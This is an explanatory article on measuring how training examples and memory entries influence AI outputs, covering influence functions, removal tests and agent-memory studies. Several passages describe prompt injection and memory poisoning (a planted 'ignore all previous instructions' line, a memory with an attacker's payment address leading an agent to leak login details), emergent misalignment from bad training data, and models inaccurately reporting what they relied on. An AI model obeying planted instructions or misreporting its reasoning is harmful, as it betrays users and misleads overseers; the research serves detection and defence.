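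All the training examples were bad advice, so these differences in influence can't come from a mixture of good and bad advice, but they could still reflect how bad the advice was. One of the most influential examples says that the Go programming language is only for games and recommends a typewriting certificate for a career in technology. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience who had asked for an advanced one.

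To test this explanation, Paulo and colleagues had a language model rate each example for wrongness, potential harm, overconfidence, subtlety and the user's vulnerability. Wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. But choosing training examples by these ratings changed the rate of misaligned answers less than choosing them by influence did. So the most influential advice tended to be more clearly wrong, but that explains only part of its effect, and the researchers don't know what explains the rest.

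They also trained a model on half good and half bad advice, and measured how often a random piece of bad advice scored higher than a random piece of good advice. This happened 99.98% of the time with WildGuard, a classifier that scores the text itself, and 91.71% of the time with influence scores from EK-FAC, the curvature-based method described earlier. WildGuard was therefore better at detecting bad advice, but removing the examples with the highest influence reduced misalignment slightly more than removing those WildGuard rated most harmful.

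The rankings also differed between models. For advice about cars, the correlation between most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Rankings from the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Telling a marketing coordinator to study game development is equally bad advice whichever model trains on it, so the rankings can't depend only on the quality of the advice.

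### The chosen behaviour decides what gets flagged

An influence score describes a training example's effect on a particular behaviour, and choosing a different behaviour can produce a different list of suspect examples. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, showed this with an image classifier simple enough to calculate the effects exactly. Ranking training examples by their effect on the loss gave a significantly different order from ranking them by their effect on the model's raw score for the correct label. Because the effects were exact, better approximations would not remove this disagreement.

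*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem with language models, which is that an answer contains much besides the behaviour that worries the developer. In one example, a model recommends violent revenge but also mentions identity checks and freedom of speech laws. Ordinary influence functions traced this reply to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. Kowal and colleagues instead measured influence on a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, in this case "evil", and found examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

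The concept method was tested on four datasets. Half of each dataset was normal, and the other half contained one kind of bad example: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to maths problems. Removing the examples with the highest scores for "evil" and retraining made the model's answers less evil. The concept method worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, was tested separately.

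A high influence score for "evil" is poor evidence that a training example's arithmetic is wrong. One of the bad solutions doubles a number it should halve. An engineer looking for mistakes like this should measure influence on answers to other maths problems, or just check the arithmetic.

Training examples that match a chosen concept also don't necessarily cause the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for those that most activated harmful "persona" features in four models. They found many stories about villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did.

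The choice of test set has a similar effect. Ghorbani and Zou estimated the value of each photograph used to train a gender classifier, using a test set balanced by sex and skin colour. Only 21% of the people in the training photographs were women, and every photograph with a negative value showed a man. These photographs were of little help for that test set, but their labels weren't necessarily wrong.

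### What turns a high score into evidence of an error

A trusted test set can provide some of this evidence, but any errors in it carry over to the scores. Suppose the engineer's answer key has the correct policy, "14 days", and pages with "30 days" get high scores for harm. If she had forgotten to update the key from "30 days", the same calculation would flag the correct pages. The key also has to be independent of the training data, since answers copied from the same websites would contain the same mistakes.

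Even with a correct key, a high score shows only that a page makes the model worse at those questions. The page may accurately describe another shop's policy. To check, the engineer has to read it and compare it with a source, such as that shop's current terms. If the page is accurate but misleads the assistant, she may still want to remove it or add a clear statement of her own shop's policy.

Preferences and career advice often have no such source, so someone has to judge them. In Min and colleagues' study, the evidence that 47 flagged labels were wrong came from the people who reviewed them, and the influence scores only determined which labels they reviewed. In the table above, when 1% of examples are wrong, deleting every flagged example without review would remove 90 wrong examples and 495 correct ones.

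## Removing one item from a prompt, a document store or an agent's memory

Information in a model's input is much easier to test than information in its weights. If the refund line is in the assistant's memory, the engineer can delete it and ask the question again within seconds. *LoRIF*, by contrast, took 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 passages on a small model.

The test is also exact, whereas an influence function gives an estimate. The weights stay the same, so the engineer can see what this model does without the line. If the model answers directly, she can avoid sampling noise by comparing the probability it gives to "30 days" with and without the line. This is harder with models that reason at length first, because the answer then depends on the reasoning they happen to write.

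### What can go wrong

Deleting a line can change more than what the model reads about refunds, and the same information can reach the model by another route.

| Problem | What can happen in the refund test |
|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The assistant says "30 days" in some runs and not in others, with the same memory |
| Replacement | The software retrieves an old email about refunds instead of the deleted line |
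| Knowledge in the weights | The model learned from other shops' websites that 30 days is common |
| Copies | A summary of January's conversations repeats the 30-day figure |
| Length and order | The prompt gets shorter and the later lines move up |
| Earlier answers | The conversation still contains the assistant's own reply of "30 days" |

Noise and changes in length can produce a difference unrelated to refunds, while the other problems mostly hide a real dependence. The problems are hard to separate afterwards. In *Authority Before Utility* (2026), for example, deleting memories could also free space in the prompt and change which distracting entries the model saw, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of the deletion rule.

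### A procedure

1. Copy the memory, the conversation and any tool data, and start every run from a fresh copy. Telling the model to ignore the line is not a substitute. As *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) points out, the withdrawn text and the model's earlier answer both stay in the conversation.
2. Choose the question and the measure, such as the share of replies that give 30 days. Decide in advance whether "a month" counts.
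3. Search the memory for copies, including summaries, and decide whether to test one entry or the information wherever it appears.
4. Ask the question several times with the line and several times without it, alternating between the two. Save the full prompts and check that nothing else differs.
5. Repeat the test with a neutral line of the same length in the same position. As a control, delete an unrelated line instead.
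6. Turn retrieval off and ask again without the line. If the assistant still says "30 days", the answer comes from its weights or from other text in the prompt.
7. If deleting the line changed nothing, remove the copies and similar entries together.
8. Report the difference and the number of runs. Then look up the shop's policy, because none of the earlier steps shows whether the line is true.

Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Suppose the assistant says "30 days" in 90% of runs with the line and 70% without it. The engineer needs about 60 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop from 90% to 15%, ten of each would be plenty.

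### Four answers without the information

Zhou and colleagues added a piece of information to trivia questions, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably X. They then removed it and asked each question four more times. To compare the answers, they used their rule described in the first section. If the model had originally given the suggested answer, they classed the information as influential when at most one of the four new answers matched that answer, classed it as non-influential when three or four did, and left it unscored when two did. If the model had originally given some other answer, they classed the information as non-influential regardless of the new answers.

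This is narrower than influence as defined at the start. If a user's wrong suggestion prompts the model to give a correction it would not otherwise have given, the suggestion still counts as non-influential, because the model did not adopt it.

By design, the rule does not depend on whether a suggestion is correct, and the results show that influence had little to do with correctness. Zhou and colleagues gave the 8-billion-weight model Qwen3-8B each question once with a correct suggestion and once with a wrong one. They reported results for the 462 questions that the model answered fairly consistently right or fairly consistently wrong without a suggestion. Of the influential suggestions, 93 were correct and 95 were wrong. The correct ones mostly supplied answers the model didn't know, and the wrong ones either replaced a right answer or filled a gap with a false one. Since the model was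 given equal numbers of correct and wrong suggestions, knowing that a suggestion was influential did not help predict whether it was true.

With only four answers, the rule's label can depend on chance. If a model would give the suggested answer half the time on its own, the rule has a 31% chance of classing the suggestion as influential, 31% of classing it as non-influential, and 38% of leaving it unscored. Such cases seem to have been uncommon. When Zhou and colleagues checked some of their labels with eight answers of each kind, suggestions classed as influential raised the share of matching answers by more than 80 percentage points on average, while those classed as non-influential still raised it by an average of 7 to 9 points.

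Deciding whether two answers match can matter as much as the number of runs. In one case, the suggested answer was "raindrops". Without the suggestion, the tested model said "raindrops" once and "rain" three times. The language model judging the answers counted only one match, so the suggestion was recorded as influential, although the tested model plainly knew the answer.

### Why an agreeing suggestion counts as non-influential

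In another case, a user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. The model answered 32, but it also answered 32 in all four runs without the suggestion. The suggestion therefore counts as non-influential under the rule, even though it matches the answer.

The suggestion may still have had some effect inside the model. If it raised the probability of "32" from 0.95 to 0.99, a test based on four answers would almost certainly miss the change. Zhou and colleagues accept this and use "non-influential" to mean no measured change in the answer. They want to help a user tell an answer the model would have given anyway from one that repeats her own suggestion.

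### Asking the model what it used

Rerunning a model to test each record means generating extra answers, so it would be easier if the model could report what it relied on. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using eleven frontier models and 1,708 questions. Every prompt asked the model to end by naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or to write "none".

Nine of the eleven models disclosed an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. The table shows six of the eleven.

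| Model | Named the suggestion when it was influential | Named it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini named the suggestion most often, but it did so almost as often when the suggestion had made no difference. Suggestions rarely influenced these models, so the percentages are based on the 126 to 396 cases per model where they did. Even so, an engineer would be unwise to rely on an assistant's statement that it did not use the refund line.

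Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models to give better reports, using a method they call CREDIT. They collected each model's responses to training questions and measured influence with the four-answer test. They rewrote only the last line of each response, naming the information if it was influential and writing "none" otherwise. They then fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses.

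They scored the reports by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of influential suggestions that the model named and the share of non-influential ones that it left out. Guessing scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B from 0.49 to 0.86. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.80 and finished between 0.85 and 0.90, above all eleven frontier models, which scored at most 0.66 on a larger set of questions. Qwen3-8B stayed at 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels, so the gain came from the influence measurements rather than from practice in writing the line. Training the model to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning also left the final line at 0.50.

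The trained models still make mistakes in both directions. When no one suggested an answer, Qwen3-8B correctly said in all four runs that Patrick Duffy played Bobby Ewing in *Dallas*. When a user suggested J.R. Ewing, it gave that answer and reported relying on nothing. Training hardly improved reports about notes in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), from 0.62 to 0.63. CREDIT changes only what models report, so it doesn't make them resist wrong suggestions. For high-stakes decisions, Zhou and colleagues recommend rerunning the model as well.

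### Removing many sentences at random

A prompt may contain a hundred sentences, and removing them one at a time takes a hundred runs. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) use fewer runs by removing many sentences at once:

1. Take the model's original response and split the supplied text into sentences.
2. Choose a random selection of sentences to keep, with each sentence having an even chance of staying.
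3. Calculate p, the probability that the model gives to its original response when it reads only that selection. This needs no new answer from the model.
4. Repeat with other random selections, then fit the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was present and 0 if not, and d is the number of sentences. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's influence score. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most weights to zero, which suits this problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about Antarctic weather, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

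Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on summaries and questions with two models. With 32 runs, their method matched or beat several alternatives, including attention weights, similarity of meaning and removing each sentence separately. By definition, no method can beat separate removal at finding the single sentence with the largest effect, but random selections are better for predicting what happens when several sentences are removed at once.

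Testing random selections of entries also gives some credit to duplicates. Suppose a prompt contains two copies of the refund line and the measure is 1 if the assistant says "30 days". When copy A is present, the measure is always 1. When A is absent, copy B is present half the time, so the measure averages 0.5. A plain straight-line fit therefore gives A a weight of 0.5, while removing A alone would show no effect. But if the assistant needed two different entries to answer, each would also get 0.5. The engineer can tell the two cases apart by looking at the individual runs, and the straight line's poor fit would be a sign that she should.

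Each new answer needs a new set of runs and a new fit, as the follow-up *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes. The scores describe only the original response, so they don't show what the model would say instead if an item were removed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues found the sentences that most influenced an answer, gave the model only those sentences, and asked whether the answer followed from them. On two sets of questions, this separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than asking the same question with the whole text. The check can catch an answer based on a misreading of the source, but it would not catch an error in the source itself, because "The refund window is 30 days" supports the answer "30 days" even if that sentence is false.

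They also hid malicious instructions in the supplied text, and their method ranked the planted instruction as the most influential item more than 95% of the time. An engineer can use this ranking to find the text that hijacked an assistant, but the ranking doesn't measure truth, since a command such as "ignore all previous instructions" is neither true nor false.

### Varying the other memory entries

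Guo and colleagues, in the *MemCredit* experiments described earlier, kept the test to one entry at a time but changed the company it was in. They gave the agent a budget of 500 tokens for memories. For each entry, they filled none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the remaining space with randomly chosen other entries. They then compared the agent's results with and without the entry:

credit of m, given S = E[result with S and m] − E[result with S alone]

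When memory holds two copies of the refund line, each copy has a credit of 1 if S is empty and 0 if S contains the other copy. The engineer can see from these two results, but not from a single average, that the line matters and that something else in memory can replace it.

The remaining entries stayed in the same order, but the text was longer with the extra entry. Guo and colleagues therefore describe their measure as the effect of including an entry, which covers any effects of its length and position as well as its content.

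Most of the 1,041 comparisons showed no difference. Guo and colleagues describe them as removals from the full set of candidate entries, so duplicates could explain why some showed no difference.

An entry's similarity to the current situation barely predicted its effect, with a rank correlation of −0.011. A small predictor trained on the measured credits did better on new tasks, but its correlation was only 0.22. Even so, an agent succeeded on 86.6% of 134 household tasks when the predictor helped choose its memories, compared with 65.7% when they were chosen by keyword search. The predictor adds one entry at a time, so it can miss two entries that help only as a pair.

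### Facts that return through the database

Changing the other entries doesn't show whether an answer comes from the weights. Raeesi and Roed designed a test for this in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026). They studied a small model (382 million weights) that its developers had trained to look up facts in a database instead of storing them in its weights. Each entry has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "United States, capital, Washington, D.C."

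They asked each question under three conditions:

- **Full:** the fact is in the database and the model can look it up.
- **Deleted, retrieval on:** the fact is gone, but the model can still search the rest of the database.
- **Deleted, retrieval off:** the fact is gone and the model has to answer alone.

If a model still answers correctly after an entry is removed from its database, the answer may come from its weights or from another entry. A correct answer with retrieval off points to the weights. If the model is right only with retrieval on, another entry must have helped. Comparing only the full database with the reduced one would not distinguish between these explanations.

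With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests. How often retrieval brought the answer back depended on what else the database contained. Raeesi and Roed used the model's original database and four kinds of database they built themselves, about countries, politicians and sports.

| Database | Correct with the fact present | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 54.6 million entries | about 46% | 0.7% |
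| Plain facts only | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored under alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Plain facts plus similar facts with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Plain facts plus other facts with the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the model still gave the right answer about two fifths as often as before. For example, after the researchers deleted the entry for the capital of the United States, the software found one that gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the US government. In the database with similar facts, it found the entry for the country's largest city instead, and the model answered "New York City". The search normally requires a minimum similarity, but the software returned the closest entry when none qualified.

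The result for the weights probably won't carry over to ordinary assistants, whose developers don't train them to leave facts out. The run with retrieval off matters more for an ordinary assistant, because it could easily have learned "30 days" in training. Raeesi and Roed also removed every entry that stated the fact under another name, because they were testing the deletion of a fact, which can require deleting more than one record.

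### Copies and clues in other memories

An agent's memory makes this kind of deletion harder because the agent writes new memories from old ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes one run in which the software wrote 967 memories from 2,795 messages. It also found that one version of the memory software mem0 copied the old text of a deleted memory into a history table. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds that deletion usually changes one copy while summaries and other copies remain.

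Deleting only the original record may have no measurable effect if a summary still contains its information. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), deleting only the original left as much of the information in the summaries as deleting nothing. Rewriting the summaries from the cleaned records, deleting them, and replacing them with a redaction notice each removed the information.

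*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison, between an agent that had read an invented secret before the original record was deleted and an otherwise matched agent that had never read it. The second agent is the memory equivalent of a model retrained without an example. With one 7-billion-weight model, a single question recovered the secret from the first agent about two thirds of the time and never from the second.

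Even if no copy of a deleted record survives, other records can imply what it said. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long conversations. For each secret, one message stated it directly and an average of eight others implied it only in combination. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse.

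The researchers deleted the message that stated the secret and everything derived from it, then asked about the secret. With one kind of memory, which retrieves whole conversation sessions, the assistant answered correctly only 17% to 29% of the time when it relied on its own search. The same models answered 97% to 99% of the questions correctly when the researchers gave them the surviving clues directly.

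A large drop after a deletion may therefore mean just that the software no longer finds the relevant records. The engineer who deletes the refund line and gets "I don't know" has learned how the answer to this question, with this search, depended on that line. A customer who words the question differently may still get "30 days". Real memories may contain fewer such clues, since Zhang, Cao and colleagues planted theirs.

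### Erasing every mention of a technique

*Is this machine playing?* avoided the problem of copies by removing a piece of knowledge wherever it appeared. Its agents had spent 30 hours on a simulated island and kept notes in two files, one for events and one for general knowledge. The researchers chose three agents, erased one item from each agent's files, and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each of four one-hour tasks.

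| Erased from the notes | True on the island? | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shattering rock makes more blocks | yes | Towers built fell from six to two |
| Blocks don't stack reliably when placed, so throw them | no | The tallest tower got taller |
| Throwing a block in mid-jump sends it higher | yes | Landing a block on a high peak took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds, but the agent got more objects onto the peak in another task |

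The researchers removed every mention, so the drop from six towers to two doesn't measure the effect of removing a single record. It does show whether the agent's ability depended on its notes or on what the model already knew, which is often more useful. The agent's other scores didn't change, so the editing probably hadn't damaged the files in general.

Five runs per version is a small sample, and twelve comparisons at the 5% level would produce 0.6 false positives on average even if the notes had no effect. The fall from six towers to two is still large enough to be convincing.

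Scores rose when the researchers erased a false note, and also when they erased a true one about throwing objects mid-jump. Without that note, the agent seems to have gone back to carrying objects up and placing them, which was slower but more reliable. An engineer who deleted every note whose removal raised a score could have deleted an accurate discovery about the island's physics. The researchers knew which notes were true because they could check them against the simulator.

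### Neutralising an entry instead of deleting it

A memory entry often contains more than one statement. If the entry reads "The refund window is 30 days. Refunds go back to the original card", deleting it removes both, and the assistant may answer differently because it has lost the second sentence.

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding memories that make agents misbehave. A language model rewrites one entry to remove the suspected harmful instruction or association while keeping the entry's harmless facts and structure. In one example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories. One looks suspicious but has no effect, while another looks ordinary but contains an attacker's payment address. Only rewriting the second stops the agent from leaking the customer's login details.

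They restart the agent just before it acts, once with the original entry and once with the rewritten one. Both runs use the same settings, tools, environment and seed, and both continue to the end of the task. The researchers record four possible effects of the rewrite:

- the agent's next action changes;
- an attack that had succeeded now fails;
- a rule violation disappears;
- a task that had failed now succeeds.

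The order in which the software retrieves memories can still vary, so the researchers repeat each pair three times and take the majority result for each effect. They discard pairs in which the rewrite failed to remove the suspect content or damaged the harmless part.

With five memories, this means rerunning the rest of the task five extra times before every action, which is too slow for a live service. Pan and colleagues therefore run the replays in advance and train a model to predict the results. On their hardest benchmark, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the predictor scored 0.24 on a measure of how well it ranks the harmful memories first. The best general-purpose model they tried scored 0.13, and random ranking would score 0.04. Even at 0.24, many of the predictor's warnings would be false alarms.

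Neutralising keeps the prompt closer to its original form than deletion does, but the result depends on which part of an entry the rewriting model classifies as suspect. If it classifies the 30-day figure as an ordinary fact, it will leave the figure in place, and the replay will show no effect. The engineer can make the edit herself if she already knows that the policy is 14 days.

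## Studies that measure influence and accuracy separately

A removal test needs a separate check against the facts, and several recent studies of agent memory include one. In some, a judge checks each memory against other evidence. In others, the researchers write the memories themselves, so they know which ones are false.

These studies found that some false memories helped, some valid ones led to failure, and robots followed a wrong memory as consistently as a right one.

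### Five ratings for each memory

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu and colleagues recorded a coding agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent succeeds if its fix passes the benchmark's tests. The researchers used three memory systems, one of them in two versions, and ran each of the four set-ups on every problem four times, for a total of 8,000 single attempts, or episodes. One system supplies a fixed collection of cards about past repairs, and the other two write new notes as the agent works.

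A second language model then read the recordings and rated the memory entries that had reached the agent.

| Rating | Question for the judge |
|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the entry apply to what the agent is doing? |
| Accuracy | Does other evidence confirm the claim, contradict it, or neither? |
| Novelty | Did the agent already have this information? |
| Influence | Did the agent act on the entry, mention it, use it to look up a fuller version, or do none of these? |
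| Effect | If the agent acted on it, did that help, harm or make no difference? |

The judge had to read the relevant steps in full, and software rejected ratings that didn't meet this requirement. For example, the judge could rate an entry's influence as "none" only after reading every step in which the agent could have acted on the entry.

Success rates ranged from 72.65% to 73.35% with memory, compared with 72.95% without it, which alone would have suggested that memory did nothing. The difference was so small because the agent acted on only 714 of the 172,194 entries that the judge assessed. Of those 714, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 had no effect. The judge could not determine the effect of the other 213.

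Whether the agent completed a task was also a poor guide to whether memory had helped or harmed it. The agent failed in 89 of the 383 episodes with a helpful entry and succeeded in 5 of the 16 with a harmful one. In one of those successes, a note about a different bug led the agent to the wrong part of the software, but a test soon ruled that part out and the agent fixed the right file. In 71 episodes, an agent with memory solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory. Only 6 of these episodes contained a helpful entry, so most of the apparent gains were probably luck.

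### False claims that helped and valid ones that misled

The two ratings that matter most here are accuracy and effect. The table covers the 437 entries that clearly helped or did harm.

| Accuracy of the entry | Helped | Did harm |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted by the evidence | 10 | 3 |
| Not contradicted | 411 | 13 |

Ten entries helped even though the evidence contradicted them. In some cases, the agent tried a suggested fix, saw it fail and found the real cause. Of the 13 harmful entries that the evidence did not contradict, 5 contained advice that the agent followed even though it was irrelevant to the task.

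Contradicted entries did harm more often (3 of 13, compared with 13 of 424), so accuracy seems to matter. But an engineer who judged entries only by their effects would have kept ten false ones and discarded up to 13 with no known error.

These numbers are small, and the cases are not independent. A single repair card accounts for 4 of the 16 harmful cases, because it misled the agent on the same task in all four runs. Two other cards each helped with a task in two runs and did harm on the same task in another run. The text of each card was the same every time, so its accuracy can't explain the difference.

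The accuracy of most entries also remained unknown. The judge could neither confirm nor contradict roughly 70% of the relevant repair cards, and the share was higher for the other two systems.

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) started from failures instead. Across five memory methods, they found 355 cases where an agent failed with memory on a task it had solved in all three runs without it. They used a language model to compare each failed run with a successful one and look for the cause.

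| Cause of the failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| The memory was wrong | 70 |
| The memory was valid but did not apply to this task | 41 |
| The agent misused a valid memory | 45 |
| The agent followed one memory when a better one was available | 28 |
| No link to any memory | 171 |

Wrong memories therefore account for only 38% of the 184 failures that the judge linked to memory. Deleting the memory might have prevented a failure in any of the first four groups, so the engineer could not identify the kind of problem from a removal test. The last group is large partly because agents sometimes fail by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it usually solved.

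One of the wrong memories was a rule for ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores. Under this rule, a task of examining an object under a lamp is finished once the object is beside the lit lamp. The run from which the software had drawn the rule contradicted it. Lee and colleagues therefore built a memory system that links each lesson to the run behind it, so that the agent can check one against the other. The agent's average score across eight sets of tasks was 90.2 with the links and 87.0 with the same lessons but no links. This check can catch a lesson that doesn't match its source, but not one that has gone out of date.

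A correct source doesn't guarantee a useful memory either. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who tested the shopping agent with eight workflows, also gave GPT-5.4 a set of 19 visual puzzles that it always solved without memory. When they had it build a memory from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, its accuracy fell to 54%. In a related test, a smaller model saved the advice to copy a grid before editing it, which is good programming practice but doesn't help in working out a puzzle's rule.

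### The limits of reading recordings

Because Xu and colleagues only read recordings, their influence rating differs from the leave-one-out effect. They illustrate the rating with an entry that says a program should wait between attempts to fetch a page. The agent reads the entry and then adds a wait. The rating depends on what the agent had done earlier:

- If it had already planned to add a wait, the entry's influence is "none".
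- If it had only asked whether a wait was needed, the influence is undetermined.
- If it had not mentioned a wait at all, it counts as having acted on the entry.

In the last case, the agent might have thought of adding a wait even without the entry, so the true effect of removing the entry could be zero. Xu and colleagues accept this and describe their ratings as an account of what happened rather than of what would have happened otherwise.

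They also did not compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. They gave the judge the accepted fix for each task, which helps it assess relevance and accuracy, but an engineer rarely has such a fix for a live agent. The method can run without one, though these results don't show how well it would work.

Some of the repair cards came from earlier attempts to fix problems that are also in the benchmark. Three of these cards supplied 7 of the 84 helpful entries for that system, so the system may look more helpful than it would on new problems.

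### Two memories and one identical present

*Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) separates influence from accuracy in a controlled experiment on robot policies. These are trained networks that choose a robot's movements from camera images, an instruction and a memory of earlier steps.

In a task called Put Back, the robot picks up a block from a tray and later has to return it to the same tray. By then the possible trays are empty, and nothing in view shows which one is right. The experiment has four steps:

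1. Create two histories in which the block came from different trays, and let each produce its own memory.
2. Bring both histories to exactly the same present, with identical images, joint positions and instructions.
3. Ask the policy for an action with each memory, using the same seed.
4. Save both actions and score each of them against both possible pasts.

The first three steps are an ablation in which one memory replaces another. The last step adds the facts, which the researchers know because they created both histories.

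They also tested a later step of a task called Swap, in which the robot exchanges two identical blocks among three trays.

| Result | Put Back | Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of histories tested | 64 | 24 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 | 24 |
| Choices that were correct | 72.9% | 50% |
| Pairs with correct choices for both memories and every seed | 20 | 0 |

In Swap, changing the memory always altered the movement slightly, but the robot headed for the same tray either way. Measuring only the change in movement would have shown influence in all 24 pairs. Success in the whole task could also have been misleading, because the same policy had completed 20 of 20 ordinary Put Back runs and 19 of 20 Swap runs before the experiment.

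In Put Back, the policy chose correctly only 11.5% of the time when the block belonged in one particular position, compared with 86.5% to 97.9% for the other three. An average over all the pairs does not show this difference.

In another experiment, Zhang, Xiang and Chen replaced robots' memories partway through ordinary Put Back runs with memories from runs that had the opposite target. Two policies each continued from this point 48 times, and the robot always went for the tray in the replacement memory, which was the wrong one. When the researchers instead rebuilt the robot's own memory, the policies succeeded in 48 and 47 of 48 runs, so the robot followed its memory just as consistently when it was false.

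The researchers repeated the crossed test on a real two-armed robot, where noise was a much bigger problem. Changing the seed altered the planned movement about nine times as much as changing the memory did, and none of the 16 pairs produced the correct choice in all four runs. The crossed test covers only moments the researchers constructed, so it does not show how often a robot faces such a decision in ordinary use.

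### The crossed design applied to the refund line

The engineer can run the same test with two imaginary shops. The manager sets the refund window at 30 days in one shop and 14 days in the other, and the assistant stores the figure for each. Everything else in the input is identical. She asks how long a customer has to request a refund, records the answer the assistant gives with each memory, and scores both answers against both policies.

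| Entry in memory | Answer | Score if the policy is 30 days | Score if the policy is 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | "30 days" | 1 | 0 |
| "14 days" | "14 days" | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the two answers gives the influence of the entry. The score columns require the policy. Zhang, Xiang and Chen combine the four scores by asking, for each possible world, how much better the matching memory does than the other one:

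benefit = ½ × [(score of the matching memory − score of the other, under policy 1) + (the same difference under policy 2)]

For the table, this is ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1. If the assistant always answered "30 days" regardless of its memory, the result would be ½ × [(1 − 1) + (0 − 0)] = 0. It would also be 0 if the entry changed only the wording, for example from "You have 30 days" to "Returns are open for 30 days".

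A benefit of 1 means that the assistant uses its memory properly and will be right whenever the memory is. It doesn't show which column describes the engineer's own shop. If her policy is 14 days and the memory has 30, the assistant will give the wrong answer because it uses its memory consistently.

### Planting memories that are known to be false

Researchers can also write false memories and compare the results with runs that have no memory. Chen, Bai and Yuille did this in *The Compliance Trap* (2026) with agents that carry out tasks on simulated websites. They wrote helpful and misleading memories of matching length and format. When a misleading memory was present throughout, the agent's first action followed it in 63% to 72% of cases, depending on the model.

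The drop in success rates varied much more. Among the cases where the agent followed the misleading memory, the success rate of the weakest of the five models fell from 23.4% to 21.3%, while that of the strongest fell from 49.0% to 23.5%. A false memory can therefore have a similar influence on two models' first actions but very different effects on their success. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that the stronger model had more successes to lose. Their choice of tasks may exaggerate the gap, because they selected 77 tasks on which memory had changed the result for at least one of two models, and the strongest model was one of the two. But the success rate of another model, which was not used to select the tasks, also fell substantially, from 46.3% to 27.8%.

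Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, tried to choose which memories to keep by comparing a model's answers with and without them. In the method, Causal Memory Intervention, the model answers a question without any memory, with one candidate memory, and with an altered version of that memory. Each answer is scored against the expected one, and Srivastava calls the gain in score from adding the memory its utility. The method keeps a memory if its utility is positive and the original version scores at least as high as the altered one. The test set had 87 questions about long conversations, with labelled memories.

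| Label | Number of memories | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 89 | +0.307 |
| Irrelevant | 348 | −0.009 |
| Harmful | 54 | −0.033 |

Utility clearly distinguished the useful memories but barely separated the harmful ones from the irrelevant ones. One likely reason is that the model answered only 3.4% of the questions correctly without memory, so a false memory usually replaced one wrong answer with another.

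The test set's builders wrote the harmful memories to mislead, often by contradicting the known answer, and labelled them as harmful. Causal Memory Intervention used these labels to screen out harmful memories, so selecting none of them is not evidence that removal tests can detect falsehood. It also used the expected answer to choose memories, and a live assistant doesn't have that answer. Srivastava acknowledges that a practical version would have to predict the labels.

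Memories labelled "harmful" did not necessarily do much harm. A simpler method that picks the three memories most similar to the question let in 53 of the 54 harmful ones but still scored 0.839, compared with 0.846 for Causal Memory Intervention, probably because it often picked the useful memory as well.

### A wrong conclusion compared with an empty memory

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) used arithmetic problems with known answers. In one, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 each and nine pens at $2 each, for a total of $46. A note wrongly lists the subtotal for the pens as $27, and the model gives a total of $55. A new conversation then starts with only a short memory of the first one, and the user points out that the subtotal for the pens is wrong.

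If the memory was blank, both main models always declined to answer. If it contained the wrong total without the prices, Llama 3.1 8B gave a wrong answer 17% of the time and Grok 4.3 57%. Neither ever recovered the right total. If the memory contained the prices and quantities instead, they found the right total at least 99% of the time.

Of eight models tested, four gave more wrong answers when their memory held the wrong total than when it was blank. The other four, from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined to answer in both cases. But when Kwon required them to fill in a field that accepted only a number, as many software tools do, they gave the remembered wrong total 72% to 100% of the time. When their memory was blank, they never gave that total, although they sometimes made up another number.

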